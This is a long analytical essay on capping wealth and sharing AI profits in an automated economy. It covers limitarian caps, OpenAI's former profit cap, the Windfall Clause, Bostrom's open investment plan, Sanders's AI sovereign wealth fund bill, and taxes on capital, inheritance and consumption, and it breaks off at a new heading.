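Suppose a founder owns all of a company worth €50 million, and the law caps personal wealth at €10 million. If the founder has to sell €40 million of ordinary shares, the buyers get 80 percent of the votes and can overrule the founder on everything.

Claassen and Robeyns answer that a share combines a right to profits with a right to vote, and that companies can separate the two. Mark Zuckerberg has 13 percent of the profit rights in Meta but 61 percent of the votes. A founder could likewise keep the votes while giving up profit rights as the company grew.

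The state could take the profit rights as payment of the tax and put them in a sovereign wealth fund that pays dividends to citizens. Founders could instead give the rights to a foundation and sit on its board. In Denmark, foundations hold most of the votes in large listed companies such as Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. The rights could also go to employees. About 6,500 American employee ownership plans already hold $2.1 trillion for 14 million people.

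Investors buy Meta shares that carry little voting power, but Meta's founder still has a huge personal stake in the share price. A founder with €10 million in a company worth €1 trillion would gain almost nothing from raising its value. One reader warned that such founders would become managers whom nobody could fire, and asked why anyone would invest with them. The Danish foundations are better evidence for the proposal, because their board members control large companies without personally owning them.

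A more serious problem is that the founder would keep most of the political power the cap was supposed to limit. Another reader pointed out that whoever controls a corporation can use its money to influence governments. Robeyns replied that the essay was only about whether private companies could survive a cap. She and Claassen also say they would prefer founders to share control with workers, citizens or others the company affects.

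Njoo would not let founders keep control. They would have five to ten years to give up everything above the cap, including the attached votes, and shares with extra votes would be valued at more than their claim on profits. This fits the political argument better, but it brings back the objection that a cap would take companies away from the people who built them.

In an automated economy, the two plans could have very different effects. A person who owned €10 million but controlled the company that ran most of the world's robots would be more powerful than any billionaire today. Anthropic's founders could already give away most of their equity and keep their majority of the votes on most decisions. A cap that counted only profit rights would not limit that kind of control.

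### Fixed caps under rapid growth

A cap fixed in dollars gets tighter as the economy grows. The US economy is more than 400 times as large in nominal dollars as it was in 1934, so Long's $50 million cap would now be more than $20 billion if it had grown with the economy.

Full automation could compress that change into about two decades. If output grew by 30 percent a year, it would grow 13.8-fold in ten years, and a fixed cap would shrink by the same factor relative to output. Americans' wealth now averages roughly $500,000 per person, or $1.3 million per household. The table shows how long the average would take to reach each cap if the cap stayed fixed and wealth grew as fast as output.

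| Cap | Multiple of average wealth now | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million per person | 20 | 101 | 11 |
| $100 million per household | 77 | 147 | 17 |
| $1 billion per person | 2,000 | 257 | 29 |

Once average wealth rose above the cap, private owners could not hold all the economy's capital even if everyone owned the maximum. The rest would have to belong to the state, foundations or other institutions. After ten more years of 30 percent annual growth, private owners could hold at most 7 percent of the total.

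Robeyns rejects the charge that limitarianism is communism, because limitarianism keeps markets and private property. That reply works in an economy growing by 2 or 3 percent a year. At 30 percent, a cap that was never raised would eventually lead to collective ownership of nearly everything, whether or not voters wanted it. Trammell and Patel note that AI entrepreneurs could still compete with one another if the state owned all the capital. State ownership therefore wouldn't have to mean central planning, but it would give whoever controlled the state control of the machines as well.

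Falling prices could change these results. If goods got cheaper as fast as output grew, total spending in dollars would stay level, and a cap set in dollars would stay the same size relative to the economy. A law written for a period of rapid growth would therefore have to specify what the cap should track.

### Relative caps and the number of owners

A cap set as a multiple of average wealth avoids this problem, because it rises with the economy. Someone at the cap could also keep reinvesting enough for their wealth to grow as fast as the average, so this cap would discourage saving less than a fixed cap would.

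Njoo's condition points to a relative cap under two assumptions. Suppose each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's satisfaction, and political harm depends on x, the person's wealth divided by the average. The condition then becomes

x × D′(x) = 1

Average wealth has dropped out, so the best cap is the same multiple of the average however rich the economy gets.

How much a cap limits the concentration of wealth depends on the multiple chosen. If nobody may own more than m times the average, the smallest number of people who could own everything is the population divided by m. Among 8 billion people, a cap of 10,000 times average wealth guarantees only that at least 800,000 people share ownership. The other 99.99 percent could own nothing, and the Gini coefficient could reach 0.9999. A cap of 100 times the average would require at least 80 million owners.

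Even the looser cap would prevent a single person from owning nearly everything. Ten thousand times the average American's wealth is about $5 billion, while a trillion dollars is about 2 million times that average. But 800,000 owners could still form a ruling class with shared interests, and the cap would not prevent them from pooling their money to influence governments. If the purpose is political equality, the multiple would have to be much lower, or the law would need a floor like Plato's.

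A cap tied to median wealth would respond better to concentration than one tied to the average. If the richest people took everything from everyone else, the median would fall and lower the cap, while the average wouldn't change. According to the blog emptywheel, some American legislators have proposed the OLIGARCH Act, a yearly wealth tax that would start at 1,000 times median household wealth.

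The ratio that Trammell and Patel mention would work similarly for income. If the highest income could be at most 100 times the median, the richest 1 percent could receive at most 67 percent of all income. The maximum would be 17 percent at 10 times the median and 95 percent at 1,000 times. The poorest half could still receive nothing in each case, because the median depends only on the person in the middle. Rich people who wanted higher incomes would have a reason to help that person, but not anyone poorer.

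A cap on each person's wealth would still let a family's total wealth grow with the number of children. A couple with ten children could pass on ten times as much as a couple with one child, if they had enough to give each child the maximum. Trammell and Patel expect that if governments held incomes within a fixed ratio, the future could belong to the people with the highest birthrates. Today, having more children usually means leaving less to each and spending less on their education. With full automation, education would no longer determine income, and if redistribution kept every child's income close to the median, large families would lose little by having more children.

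## Limits on AI profits and plans for shared ownership

A country could limit what AI companies pay their investors, or give the public part ownership of the companies, instead of capping personal fortunes. Either approach would act on profits before they became part of anyone's fortune. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, limited its investors' returns for several years and then dropped the limit.

### OpenAI's profit cap

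OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later decided it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it set up a for-profit company whose investors and employees could earn only a limited return. OpenAI (2019) limited first-round investors to 100 times what they put in, and expected to set lower limits for later investors. In an example from TechCrunch, a first-round investor who put in $10 million could take out up to $1 billion. Profits above the limits would go to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company.

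OpenAI's cap limited the return on an investment but not the investor's total wealth. With a cap of 100 times the investment, someone who put in $10 billion could have taken out $1 trillion and then invested it in a company without a cap. But OpenAI's cap did limit the total that its investors could receive if the company came to dominate the economy.

OpenAI's profit cap may have been loosening before it ended. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, news outlets reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, but OpenAI never acknowledged this. At that rate, a cap of 100 times an investment would rise to about 620 times after ten years.

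In a May 2025 letter to employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would switch to ordinary stock (OpenAI, 2025). He wrote that a profit cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies." He also wrote that OpenAI might eventually need trillions of dollars.

A company with a cap has a harder time raising money than rivals without one. But if competition were going to keep profits modest, the cap would rarely have applied, and investors would have had little reason to want it removed. Some investors may already have been close to the cap. A commenter on *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* calculated that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, a valuation of $300 billion would have brought the first investors to their limit. The commenter did not account for the portion of the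 company that later investors received, so the first investors were probably still some way below the limit.

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26 percent of the company. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion. The foundation still appoints the company's board, but investors can now earn unlimited returns.

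The nonprofit thus exchanged a claim on the largest profits for a fixed share of all profits. The table compares what it would have received under the old limits with what a 26 percent stake brings, assuming those limits had allowed investors and employees $1 trillion in total.

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit under the cap | Foundation with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
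| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if the total stays below about $1.35 trillion. It is much worse if AI companies earn most of the world's income, which is the case the cap was meant for.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes Zvi's objection that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. OpenAI responds that the foundation also holds a warrant, a right to extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 17 percent a year. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" without giving an amount. To match the old cap in the $10 trillion case, the extra equity would have to raise the foundation's stake from 26 to 90 percent.

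### The Windfall Clause

A company could also promise to give away part of any enormous profits without limiting what its investors may earn. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested this, according to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) turned the suggestion into a proposed contract that AI companies would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits.

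The amount a company owes depends on its yearly profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this band | Payment |
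|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would owe $488 billion, or just under 10 percent of its profit. Shared equally among 8 billion people, that comes to about $60 each. The owners would keep $4.5 trillion before taxes. Even if one company's profit equaled the world's output, the clause would take only 47 percent of it. The clause could therefore make poor people better off, depending on how its managers spent the money, but it would not limit how large a fortune could grow.

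Signing would cost little in advance because few companies will ever earn so much. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of reaching this level in 2060 and would then owe the same sum every year forever. They put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (They take off 10 percent for each year of waiting. Dividing by 1.1 for each year, the usual way to apply a 10 percent discount rate, gives about $1.1 billion.)

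The low expected cost also makes the clause easier to justify under American corporate law, which requires directors to act in the company's interests. Courts judge directors' decisions by what the directors could expect at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. The options later earned him more than $5.3 billion. If anyone had known this in advance, it would have been absurd pay for running a company of that size.

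O'Keefe and colleagues accept that government taxes on such profits might be better than the clause, and would let the contract reduce what companies owe under it if taxes got very high. But a few companies could agree to the clause without waiting for a political majority, and the money could go to people in any country, whereas governments spend most tax revenue at home.

High rates could also discourage investment. Suppose a project earns 20 percent a year. If the company pays 25 percent of that in tax and 50 percent under the clause, with neither payment reducing the other, its owners keep a return of 5 percent a year. Many owners would rather invest elsewhere. This problem affects only companies earning more than a tenth of world output, but in a fully automated economy those companies might do much of the world's investing.

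Companies also have to believe that their rivals will keep the promise. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models companies racing to deploy powerful AI. In the model, companies gain from joining such a clause in a wide range of cases, join more often when the race is more dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are.

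OpenAI's cap is a discouraging precedent. The company's 2019 announcement allowed for changes to the structure, and OpenAI made them once the cap made it harder to raise money. A contract that outsiders could enforce in court would be harder to escape, though O'Keefe and colleagues concede that careful drafting can't stop a company determined to break the law.

### Legal caps on AI profits

A government could cap AI companies' profits by law and tax away anything above the cap. This wouldn't depend on companies volunteering, and because the cap would apply to all of them, none would lose investors to an uncapped domestic rival. Elected governments, rather than a nonprofit's board, would decide how to spend the money, for example on a basic income.

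A profit cap would be difficult to design. If it were a dollar amount, a company could split in three and earn three times as much for the same owners. If it were a multiple of the money invested, as at OpenAI, a company would have a reason to spend more than it needed to. Under either design, a company that reached the cap would gain nothing from earning more. It might then cut its prices, which would help its customers, or raise its managers' pay. O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately kept every rate in the Windfall Clause below 100 percent to avoid this problem.

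A cap on profits would still let someone build an unlimited fortune by owning shares in many companies. But if it limited every company to the same modest rate of return, large investors could no longer earn much higher rates of return than small ones. That would remove one of the two reasons Trammell and Patel give for expecting wealth to concentrate. The other, that some people save more than others, would remain.

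Under a national cap, investors could also move their money to countries without one, and countries with no large AI companies would collect nothing.

### Bostrom's open investment plan

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes to spread ownership by letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in the companies that build AGI. The United States, or whichever country hosted the companies, would set safety rules and could block dangerous products. He compares this to how the American government controls weapons makers such as Lockheed Martin as their main customer and regulator, usually without owning shares in them.

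In return, governments would promise not to nationalize the companies or impose confiscatory taxes on them, so the plan does more to protect large fortunes than to limit them. Bostrom hopes that if powerful people in many countries own shares, they will defend the companies' property rights, and rival governments will have less reason to race or resort to sabotage.

He argues that his plan would also be fairer than an American government project. He puts the Gini coefficient for stock ownership worldwide at 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalized AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the worldwide coefficient for AGI ownership would be about 0.96, because 95.8 percent of people would have no stake.

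The comparison assumes that people would own AI companies in about the same proportions as they own other stocks, but founders and early investors hold much larger stakes in AI companies. It also measures inequality across the whole world. Among Americans, equal stakes in a national project would give a coefficient of zero, compared with roughly 0.9 for stocks now. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little say under his plan, though he thinks they would have even less under the realistic alternatives. Charities and governments could buy shares for them.

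In one version of the plan, governments would favor a single company and hold back its competitors, partly so that it could slow down for safety. That company might earn the kind of lasting rent that let one owner buy up most of the capital in Wossnig's simulation.

*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* recounts Wei Dai's objection that the plan would reward founders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. Dai had declined to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid contributing to that danger. When Dai wrote about this in 2025, the company was planning to raise money at a $170 billion valuation.

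Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating wealth from people who followed the rules of their time. He would accept higher top tax rates, such as an extra 10 percent on incomes above $1 trillion, but not rates close to 100 percent. His objection applies better to gains people have already made than to future ones, because a government that announced a steep tax before anyone earned trillions wouldn't be changing the rules afterward.

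### Half the stock of the AI companies

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the American public half of every large AI company. Each company would pay a one-time tax of 50 percent, in stock, to a new sovereign wealth fund. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Other companies would owe it when they reached that size. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI business first.

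Sanders wrote in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that stock is far more valuable than profits. A tax on profits raises nothing from a company that is still losing money, even if investors value it at a trillion dollars. Stock also carries votes. Seven commissioners would use the fund's votes to block decisions they considered harmful. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list provided by Congress.

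Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would start with $7 trillion. It would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 per American if the government spent it all on direct payments. The office adds that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but a drop in their value would still shrink the fund and the payments.

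The tax would halve existing AI fortunes without setting a maximum. A founder's 10 percent stake in a $1 trillion company would fall from $100 billion to $50 billion. If the founder reinvested all returns, the fortune would grow back to $100 billion in about seven years at a return of 10 percent a year, or in less than three years at 30 percent.

The bill could still limit private owners' combined share of capital. If AI companies eventually owned nearly all productive capital and the fund kept its half, everyone else together could own only the other half, but the tax would not stop one person from acquiring all of that half.

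Whether the fund kept its half would depend on how much it paid out compared with what other owners spent. Suppose the other owners spend a fifth of their returns and reinvest the rest, and ignore any stock the fund receives from newly taxed companies. At a return of 10 percent, the other owners' holdings grow by 8 percent a year, while the fund grows by only 5 percent after paying out 5 percent of its value. The fund's share falls from 50 to 30 percent in 30 years. At a return of 50 percent, the fund grows by 45 percent a year and the others' holdings by 40 percent, so the fund's share rises to 74 percent over the same period. The two grow equally fast at a return of 25 percent. A fixed 5 percent payout is therefore much easier to sustain in the explosive growth that some people expect from full automation than in an ordinary economy.

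In *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Leddy reports the main objection, which comes from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. DeHaven argues that the government can't remain neutral if it owns half of the AI companies, because it also buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. He adds that the funds in Norway and Alaska invest money from natural resources that their governments already owned or controlled.

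Sanders answers the point about ownership by arguing that AI companies trained their models on humanity's shared knowledge, so the public already has a claim to what the models earn. That supports giving the public a share but doesn't justify setting it at half. On neutrality, the bill allows at most four commissioners from one party and sets conflict-of-interest rules. But the commission must also promote workers' welfare and public safety, so the fund is meant to be an active owner. People who think AI companies already have too much influence over government may prefer an active public owner to leaving the companies' founders in charge.

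Other critics told The Center Square that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. A company that moved would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or if most of its shareholders remained the same. The rule would be less effective for new companies that started elsewhere. The threshold could also cause trouble, since a young company would owe nothing at $199 million in sales but half its stock at $200 million.

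### Buying a public share

AI companies have endorsed milder versions of the idea. The bill's summary quotes OpenAI's April 2026 proposal for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth." It also quotes Anthropic's support for national funds with stakes in AI.

A stake for every citizen would increase the wealth of those who have the least, particularly the many Americans who own no stocks. Its effect on the largest fortunes would depend on how the fund got its assets. Sanders's estimate implies that the AI companies are worth about $14 trillion. If the government took half of that, private owners would have $7 trillion left. If it bought half at market prices, they would have $7 trillion in stock and $7 trillion in cash, which they could invest in other machines.

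Buying shares also means paying owners today for profits that investors already expect. The public would gain only if the shares returned more than the government spent or borrowed to buy them. Even so, a purchase would avoid the objection to confiscation and protect people who own nothing if AI proved worth far more than investors now expect.

### Giving citizens control of the machines

Universal basic capital would give every citizen assets, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies, so that they could live on the dividends. Trammell and Ho compare it with other ways of sharing the gains from AGI by how much control over capital each gives citizens. The table lists them from least control to most.

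| Arrangement | What citizens control |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing, since owners decide whether to give |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for politicians, who can tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Their votes, plus the state's power as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, with dividends and possibly votes |
| Universal basic capital with shutdown switches | Their own shares, plus direct command of particular machines |

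Shareholders keep their claim on a company's dividends wherever it moves, while a government can tax and regulate a company only where it does business. However, Trammell and Ho note that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than they would have as millions of separate shareholders.

None of these arrangements limits what a rich person can own. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for the state to hand out capital, when people could use a cash income to buy shares themselves. People used to living on wages might save too little. Widely held capital might protect everyone from domination by a few owners, a benefit that individual buyers would have little reason to consider. And the state might manage capital more cheaply, especially if only large investors could buy into private companies.

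If people could sell their shares, ownership might soon become concentrated again, as it did in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. A ban would prevent such sales, but citizens who lived on their dividends would still own a shrinking share of all capital as other people reinvested theirs. Suppose citizens' accounts hold 30 percent of all capital and their owners spend all their dividends. If the remaining capital grows by 8 percent a year, the accounts hold only 4 percent of the total after 30 years. Their owners would be no poorer than before but would have little influence. To keep the original share, the accounts would have to reinvest part of the dividends automatically, leaving citizens less to live on at first.

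In the shutdown-switch thought experiment, each citizen would own some valuable equipment and have a device to direct it, turn it off or destroy it. Citizens could stop production together, as workers do when they strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea might sound "cartoonish" and that building ways to destroy critical infrastructure would carry immense risks. They include it to show that control over capital can go beyond a legal claim, which matters to people who fear that democracy won't survive once human workers are no longer needed.

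Bostrom suggests similar switches to protect foreign investors if the American government tried to seize the companies. Several countries would hold cryptographic keys to American data centers, and the machines would keep running only while enough of those countries sent approval. No single country could shut the machines down, but two-thirds of the group might be able to.

Citizens' switches would face the problem Kulveit raised about relying on the power to destroy, because whoever commanded the remaining machines would have a reason to disable the switches. New machines would also need switches. If every machine had one today but new machines had none, and the stock of machines grew by 30 percent a year, citizens could turn off only about 7 percent of it after a decade.

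## Taxes and spending rules that would act as a ceiling

A yearly tax on wealth can limit a fortune even if the rate is far below the 100 percent of a legal cap. Suppose a fortune W grows at rate g after its owner's spending, and the owner pays a yearly tax at rate t on everything above a threshold T. Each year the fortune changes by

gW − t(W − T)

If t is higher than g, each extra dollar adds more to the tax bill than to the year's gains. Growth stops when the two are equal, which happens at

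W = tT ÷ (t − g)

If t is equal to g or lower, a fortune above the threshold grows forever.

| Yearly growth before tax | Yearly tax above $1 billion | Where the fortune settles |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | $5 billion |
| 20% | 5% | No limit |
| 20% | 25% | $5 billion |
| 20% | 40% | $2 billion |

A 5 percent tax that acts as a ceiling in an ordinary economy would stop doing so once automation pushed growth above 5 percent. A law meant to last would have to raise the rate along with returns and account for owners who respond by spending less. If capital earns 20 percent a year, only a rate above 20 percent limits the fortune of someone who spends nothing.

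A tax rate t just above the growth rate g brings a fortune down to its ceiling very slowly, because the gap between them shrinks by only t − g a year. With 4 percent growth and a 5 percent tax, a $100 billion fortune would still be worth more than $50 billion after 69 years.

Much lower rates are enough to limit a fortune's share of total wealth. Suppose the threshold is m times average wealth, and average wealth grows at rate n. The largest fortunes then settle at

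tm ÷ (t − (g − n))

times the average, provided t is greater than g − n. If large fortunes grow by 20 percent a year and average wealth by 18 percent, a tax of 3 percent above 1,000 times the average holds them at 3,000 times the average. If average wealth grew by only 10 percent, the rate would have to exceed 10 percent.

A tax on income from capital automatically raises more money as returns rise, but no rate below 100 percent stops the growth of a fortune whose owner reinvests everything. At a return of 20 percent and a tax of 75 percent, such a fortune still grows by 5 percent a year. A flat income tax still slows concentration. If a richer family's fortune would otherwise grow by 8 percent a year and a poorer family's by 6 percent, a 50 percent tax reduces these rates to 4 and 3 percent, so the richer family takes twice as long to pull ahead by any given ratio.

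Trammell and Patel recommend a highly progressive tax on capital. They think only redistributing capital itself would keep both income and power widely spread. They consider several other measures, some of which could also act as ceilings.

### Inheritance taxes

Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidize small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. They expect this to reduce saving by less than a tax on the living would, because people usually care less about their heirs' wealth than about their own spending. Roughly half of what people leave behind is left over because they died earlier than they had planned for.

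An inheritance tax comes only once a generation, so it has to offset decades of growth. At 4 percent a year, a fortune more than triples in 30 years, and a tax on large estates must exceed 69 percent to keep the fortune from growing from one generation to the next. At 20 percent a year, the fortune becomes 237 times as large, and the rate must exceed 99.5 percent. Longer lives would also raise the required rate. If a family paid the tax once a century, even 4 percent growth would require a rate of more than 98 percent.

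Zvi doesn't expect the very rich in this scenario to die at all, so an inheritance tax would collect nothing from them. He also thinks that an inheritance tax large enough to matter would distort people's decisions far more than an ordinary wealth tax. An inheritance tax could largely serve as a ceiling while people still die at the usual ages and returns are modest, but it would fail in the conditions that Trammell and Patel worry about most.

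### A minimum spending rule

American foundations already have to spend a minimum share of their assets. Trammell and Patel suggest a similar rule for individuals, either every year or over a lifetime, with a cap on what they could leave to heirs. If the state confiscated whatever people failed to spend, the rule would amount to "a somewhat ham-fisted 100% tax on saving above some bar." They think it might still be useful because it is simple and politicians wouldn't have to call it a tax.

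The two owners both earn 10 percent a year, but the first saves 80 percent of it and the second saves 60 percent. A rule that everyone must spend at least 40 percent of their income would cut the first owner's growth from 8 percent a year to 6, the same as the second owner's. The ratio between their fortunes would then stay constant, but the first owner would keep any existing lead and could still pull ahead by earning higher returns. To stop a fortune from growing, the rule would have to require its owner to spend the entire return.

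Zvi objects that spending is hard to define and that the rule would cause enormous waste, as people used up resources just to comply. Trammell and Patel concede that some people would "spend" on things close to investment, such as research. The rule would spread ownership more if people met it by giving away shares than if they met it by buying yachts.

At the bottom of the wealth distribution, Trammell and Patel think a maximum spending rate might be necessary, because people without wages couldn't rebuild savings they had used up.

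### Taxing land and other natural resources

Taxes on natural resources such as land avoid two problems with taxing machines, because owners can't respond by producing less land or moving it abroad. But the revenue can't exceed the rent. If an acre earns $1,000 a year in rent, nobody would want to own it at a higher tax than that.

This limits the total tax to the share of income that natural resources earn, which Trammell and Patel estimate is about 5 percent at present. The share is higher if it includes urban land, which is valuable mainly because other people are nearby. Governments also have trouble separating the value of land from the value of what people have built on it. A farm's price, for example, includes its irrigation system.

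During rapid growth, even a tax that took all resource income would leave the owners of machines with most of what the economy produced, and their fortunes could keep growing. Zvi still thinks governments should tax resources for the revenue. The tax would limit concentration most after growth had slowed. If the economy reached physical limits and nearly all income went to the owners of land and energy, it could collect nearly all income.

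*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) applies the argument to other things in fixed supply, such as radio frequencies, satellite orbital slots and datasets that nobody can recreate. The argument also applies to monopoly profits, because a company that earns more than it needs to attract investors would keep operating if the state took the excess. In Wossnig's simulation, a lasting profit of this kind let one foreign owner acquire most of a country's capital, so taxing it would remove a cause of concentration. Such profits are hard to tell apart from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

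### Would a consumption tax be better?

The economist Tom Holden objected to taxing capital. Zvi reports that Holden would tax consumption instead, because he thinks inequality matters only in what people consume. In Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen quotes one of Holden's reasons, which is that a tax on capital would reduce the economy's growth rate if capital were essentially the only input to production. Today such a tax makes the economy smaller than it would otherwise be, but doesn't permanently slow its growth. Albrecht cites Basil Halperin's related point that a government with no wages left to tax could still tax consumption or land.

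Korinek and Lockwood explain why a consumption tax discourages saving less than a tax on capital income does. Suppose someone has $100, capital earns 10 percent a year, and the state charges a 100 percent sales tax. The $100 buys $50 worth of goods today or $55 worth a year from now, so waiting still brings 10 percent more. A 50 percent tax on capital income would cut that gain to 5 percent.

In an economy without wages, a consumption tax that never changes has the same effect on what people can buy as a one-time levy on everyone's existing wealth. If the tax rate is c, the equivalent levy is

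c ÷ (1 + c)

A 100 percent consumption tax is thus equivalent to a levy of 50 percent, and a 900 percent tax to a levy of 90 percent. If the state shares the revenue equally, consumption becomes almost equal as the rate rises, and in theory nobody has a reason to save less. In practice, very high rates would encourage evasion and black markets. Korinek and Lockwood find that if these problems limit how high the consumption tax can go, a government that wants more equality should also tax capital income.

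Trammell and Patel accept the point about efficiency in a note added in January 2026, but reply that a flat consumption tax can still let capital become completely concentrated, because an owner pays nothing on money that stays invested. In the earlier example, the two fortunes would keep growing by 8 and 6 percent. To prevent concentration, they write, people's future tax bills must take a larger share of their wealth the richer they are. A consumption tax with higher rates for big spenders might achieve this, but if the government couldn't commit to keeping those rates, the rich could put off spending until the rates fell.

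The law professor Brian Galle also doubts, in *Consumption Taxes and the Constitution* (2026), that consumption taxes adequately address inequality. Under a 900 percent tax, a person with $10 billion could buy only $1 billion worth of goods but would still own $10 billion in companies and control the votes attached to them. The tax would have little effect on someone who wanted wealth for its own sake.

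Holden's proposal is better if the aim is to give everyone a similar standard of living with the least harm to growth. It would do much less to limit political power. A government could count campaign donations as consumption, which would make them ten times as expensive at a 900 percent tax rate, but buying a newspaper or keeping control of an AI company would still be an untaxed investment.

### Would workers pay for a tax on capital?

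Albrecht argues that workers would bear much of a tax on capital, even if the owners of capital paid it to the government. If the tax pushes the return below what savers require, they spend their money instead of replacing worn-out machines. The remaining machines become scarcer and earn more until savers again get the return they require. With fewer machines, workers produce less and earn less. An agreement among all governments could stop capital from moving abroad, but people could still choose to save less.

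The small economy of 100 workers can illustrate how large this effect might be, using the version with an elasticity of 2 and machines that cost $200,000, where growth stopped at 900 machines. Savers now want their 3 percent return after tax, and the state divides all the tax revenue equally among the workers.

| Tax on income from machines | Machines in the long run | Pay per worker | Tax revenue per worker | Total per worker |
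|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | $112,000 | $0 | $112,000 |
| 25% | 544 | $98,000 | $10,900 | $108,900 |
| 50% | 261 | $82,900 | $15,700 | $98,600 |

With a 50 percent tax, workers end up 12 percent poorer even though they receive all the revenue. They would gain at first, because while all 900 machines were still running, the tax would bring each worker $27,000 a year on top of an unchanged wage. If 5 percent of the machines wore out each year and none were replaced, their number would fall to 261 in about 24 years.

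The tax does reduce inequality. If one person owned all the machines, that person's after-tax income from them would fall from $5.4 million to $1.6 million. Zvi suspects Albrecht says redistribution doesn't help because Albrecht is thinking about how much workers can consume, whereas Trammell and Patel are concerned with how unequal people are.

Under full automation, wages depend much less on the number of machines, or not at all. If machines and workers are perfect substitutes, a tax on capital can't lower the $70,000 wage, so workers keep the whole transfer. Machines earn 10 percent a year after depreciation, so savers who want a 3 percent return after tax will keep buying more machines as long as the tax on this income is below 70 percent.

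Albrecht's Scenario C lies in between, because wages keep rising as capital accumulates without limit. With an elasticity of 2 and machines that cost $100,000, a 50 percent tax stops accumulation at about 11,000 machines. Each worker then earns $269,500 and receives another $331,000 from the tax. Without the tax, wages would eventually exceed that total, but only after the economy had built about 69,000 machines. Albrecht's objection is therefore strongest during the transition, when most people still live on wages, and is mostly about slower growth once wages hardly matter.

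He may also overstate how strongly the richest owners would respond to a tax. If most capital belonged to people who save for its own sake, they might keep saving even after a tax reduced their returns, and the tax would then fall mainly on them.

### What slower growth would cost

Korinek and Lockwood consider an extreme case in which AI systems, or a few people who already consume all they want, own all the capital and reinvest most of their income. A consumption tax would then raise very little. Everyone else would live on the revenue from a yearly tax on capital. A government that wants to do its best for them must choose between larger payments now and faster growth, which Korinek and Lockwood compare to deciding how much to harvest from a growing tree.

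In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent a year. If people care more about keeping their consumption steady over time, and capital would grow by 20 percent a year without the tax, the best rate is about 11 percent. Both rates are too low to stop the owners' capital from growing. Stopping that growth would take a rate of 16.7 percent, since $100 of capital grows to $120 before the state collects the tax, and $20 is a sixth of $120. The table shows what people would receive if the economy started with $100,000 of capital per person.

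| Yearly tax on capital | Growth after tax | First yearly payment | Payment 10 years later | Payment 30 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 15% | $4,800 | $19,800 | $335,000 |
| 10.6% | 7% | $12,700 | $25,700 | $106,000 |
| 16.7% | 0% | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The ceiling pays people the most at the start, but after 30 years they receive about a seventeenth of what the 4 percent tax would have given them. A tax designed to support the population is thus very different from one designed to limit fortunes, and people who don't mind inequality would have good reason to prefer the lower rate.

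The cost is this large because people spend all the revenue. Suppose the state collected 16.7 percent of private capital each year, paid out only 4 percent of all capital, public and private, and invested the rest. Private fortunes would not grow, but total capital would still grow by 15 percent a year. The payments would be the same as in the first row, and after 30 years the state would own almost 99 percent of the capital.

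A government could put the revenue into investment accounts for people with little capital, to avoid both stagnation and state ownership. Trammell and Patel think such subsidies could partly make up for the fall in saving by the rich. But if the rich earn higher returns, moving capital away from them still slows growth. This approach, combined with a threshold tied to average wealth, would let total private capital grow while limiting each person's share.

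### Token taxes and robot permits

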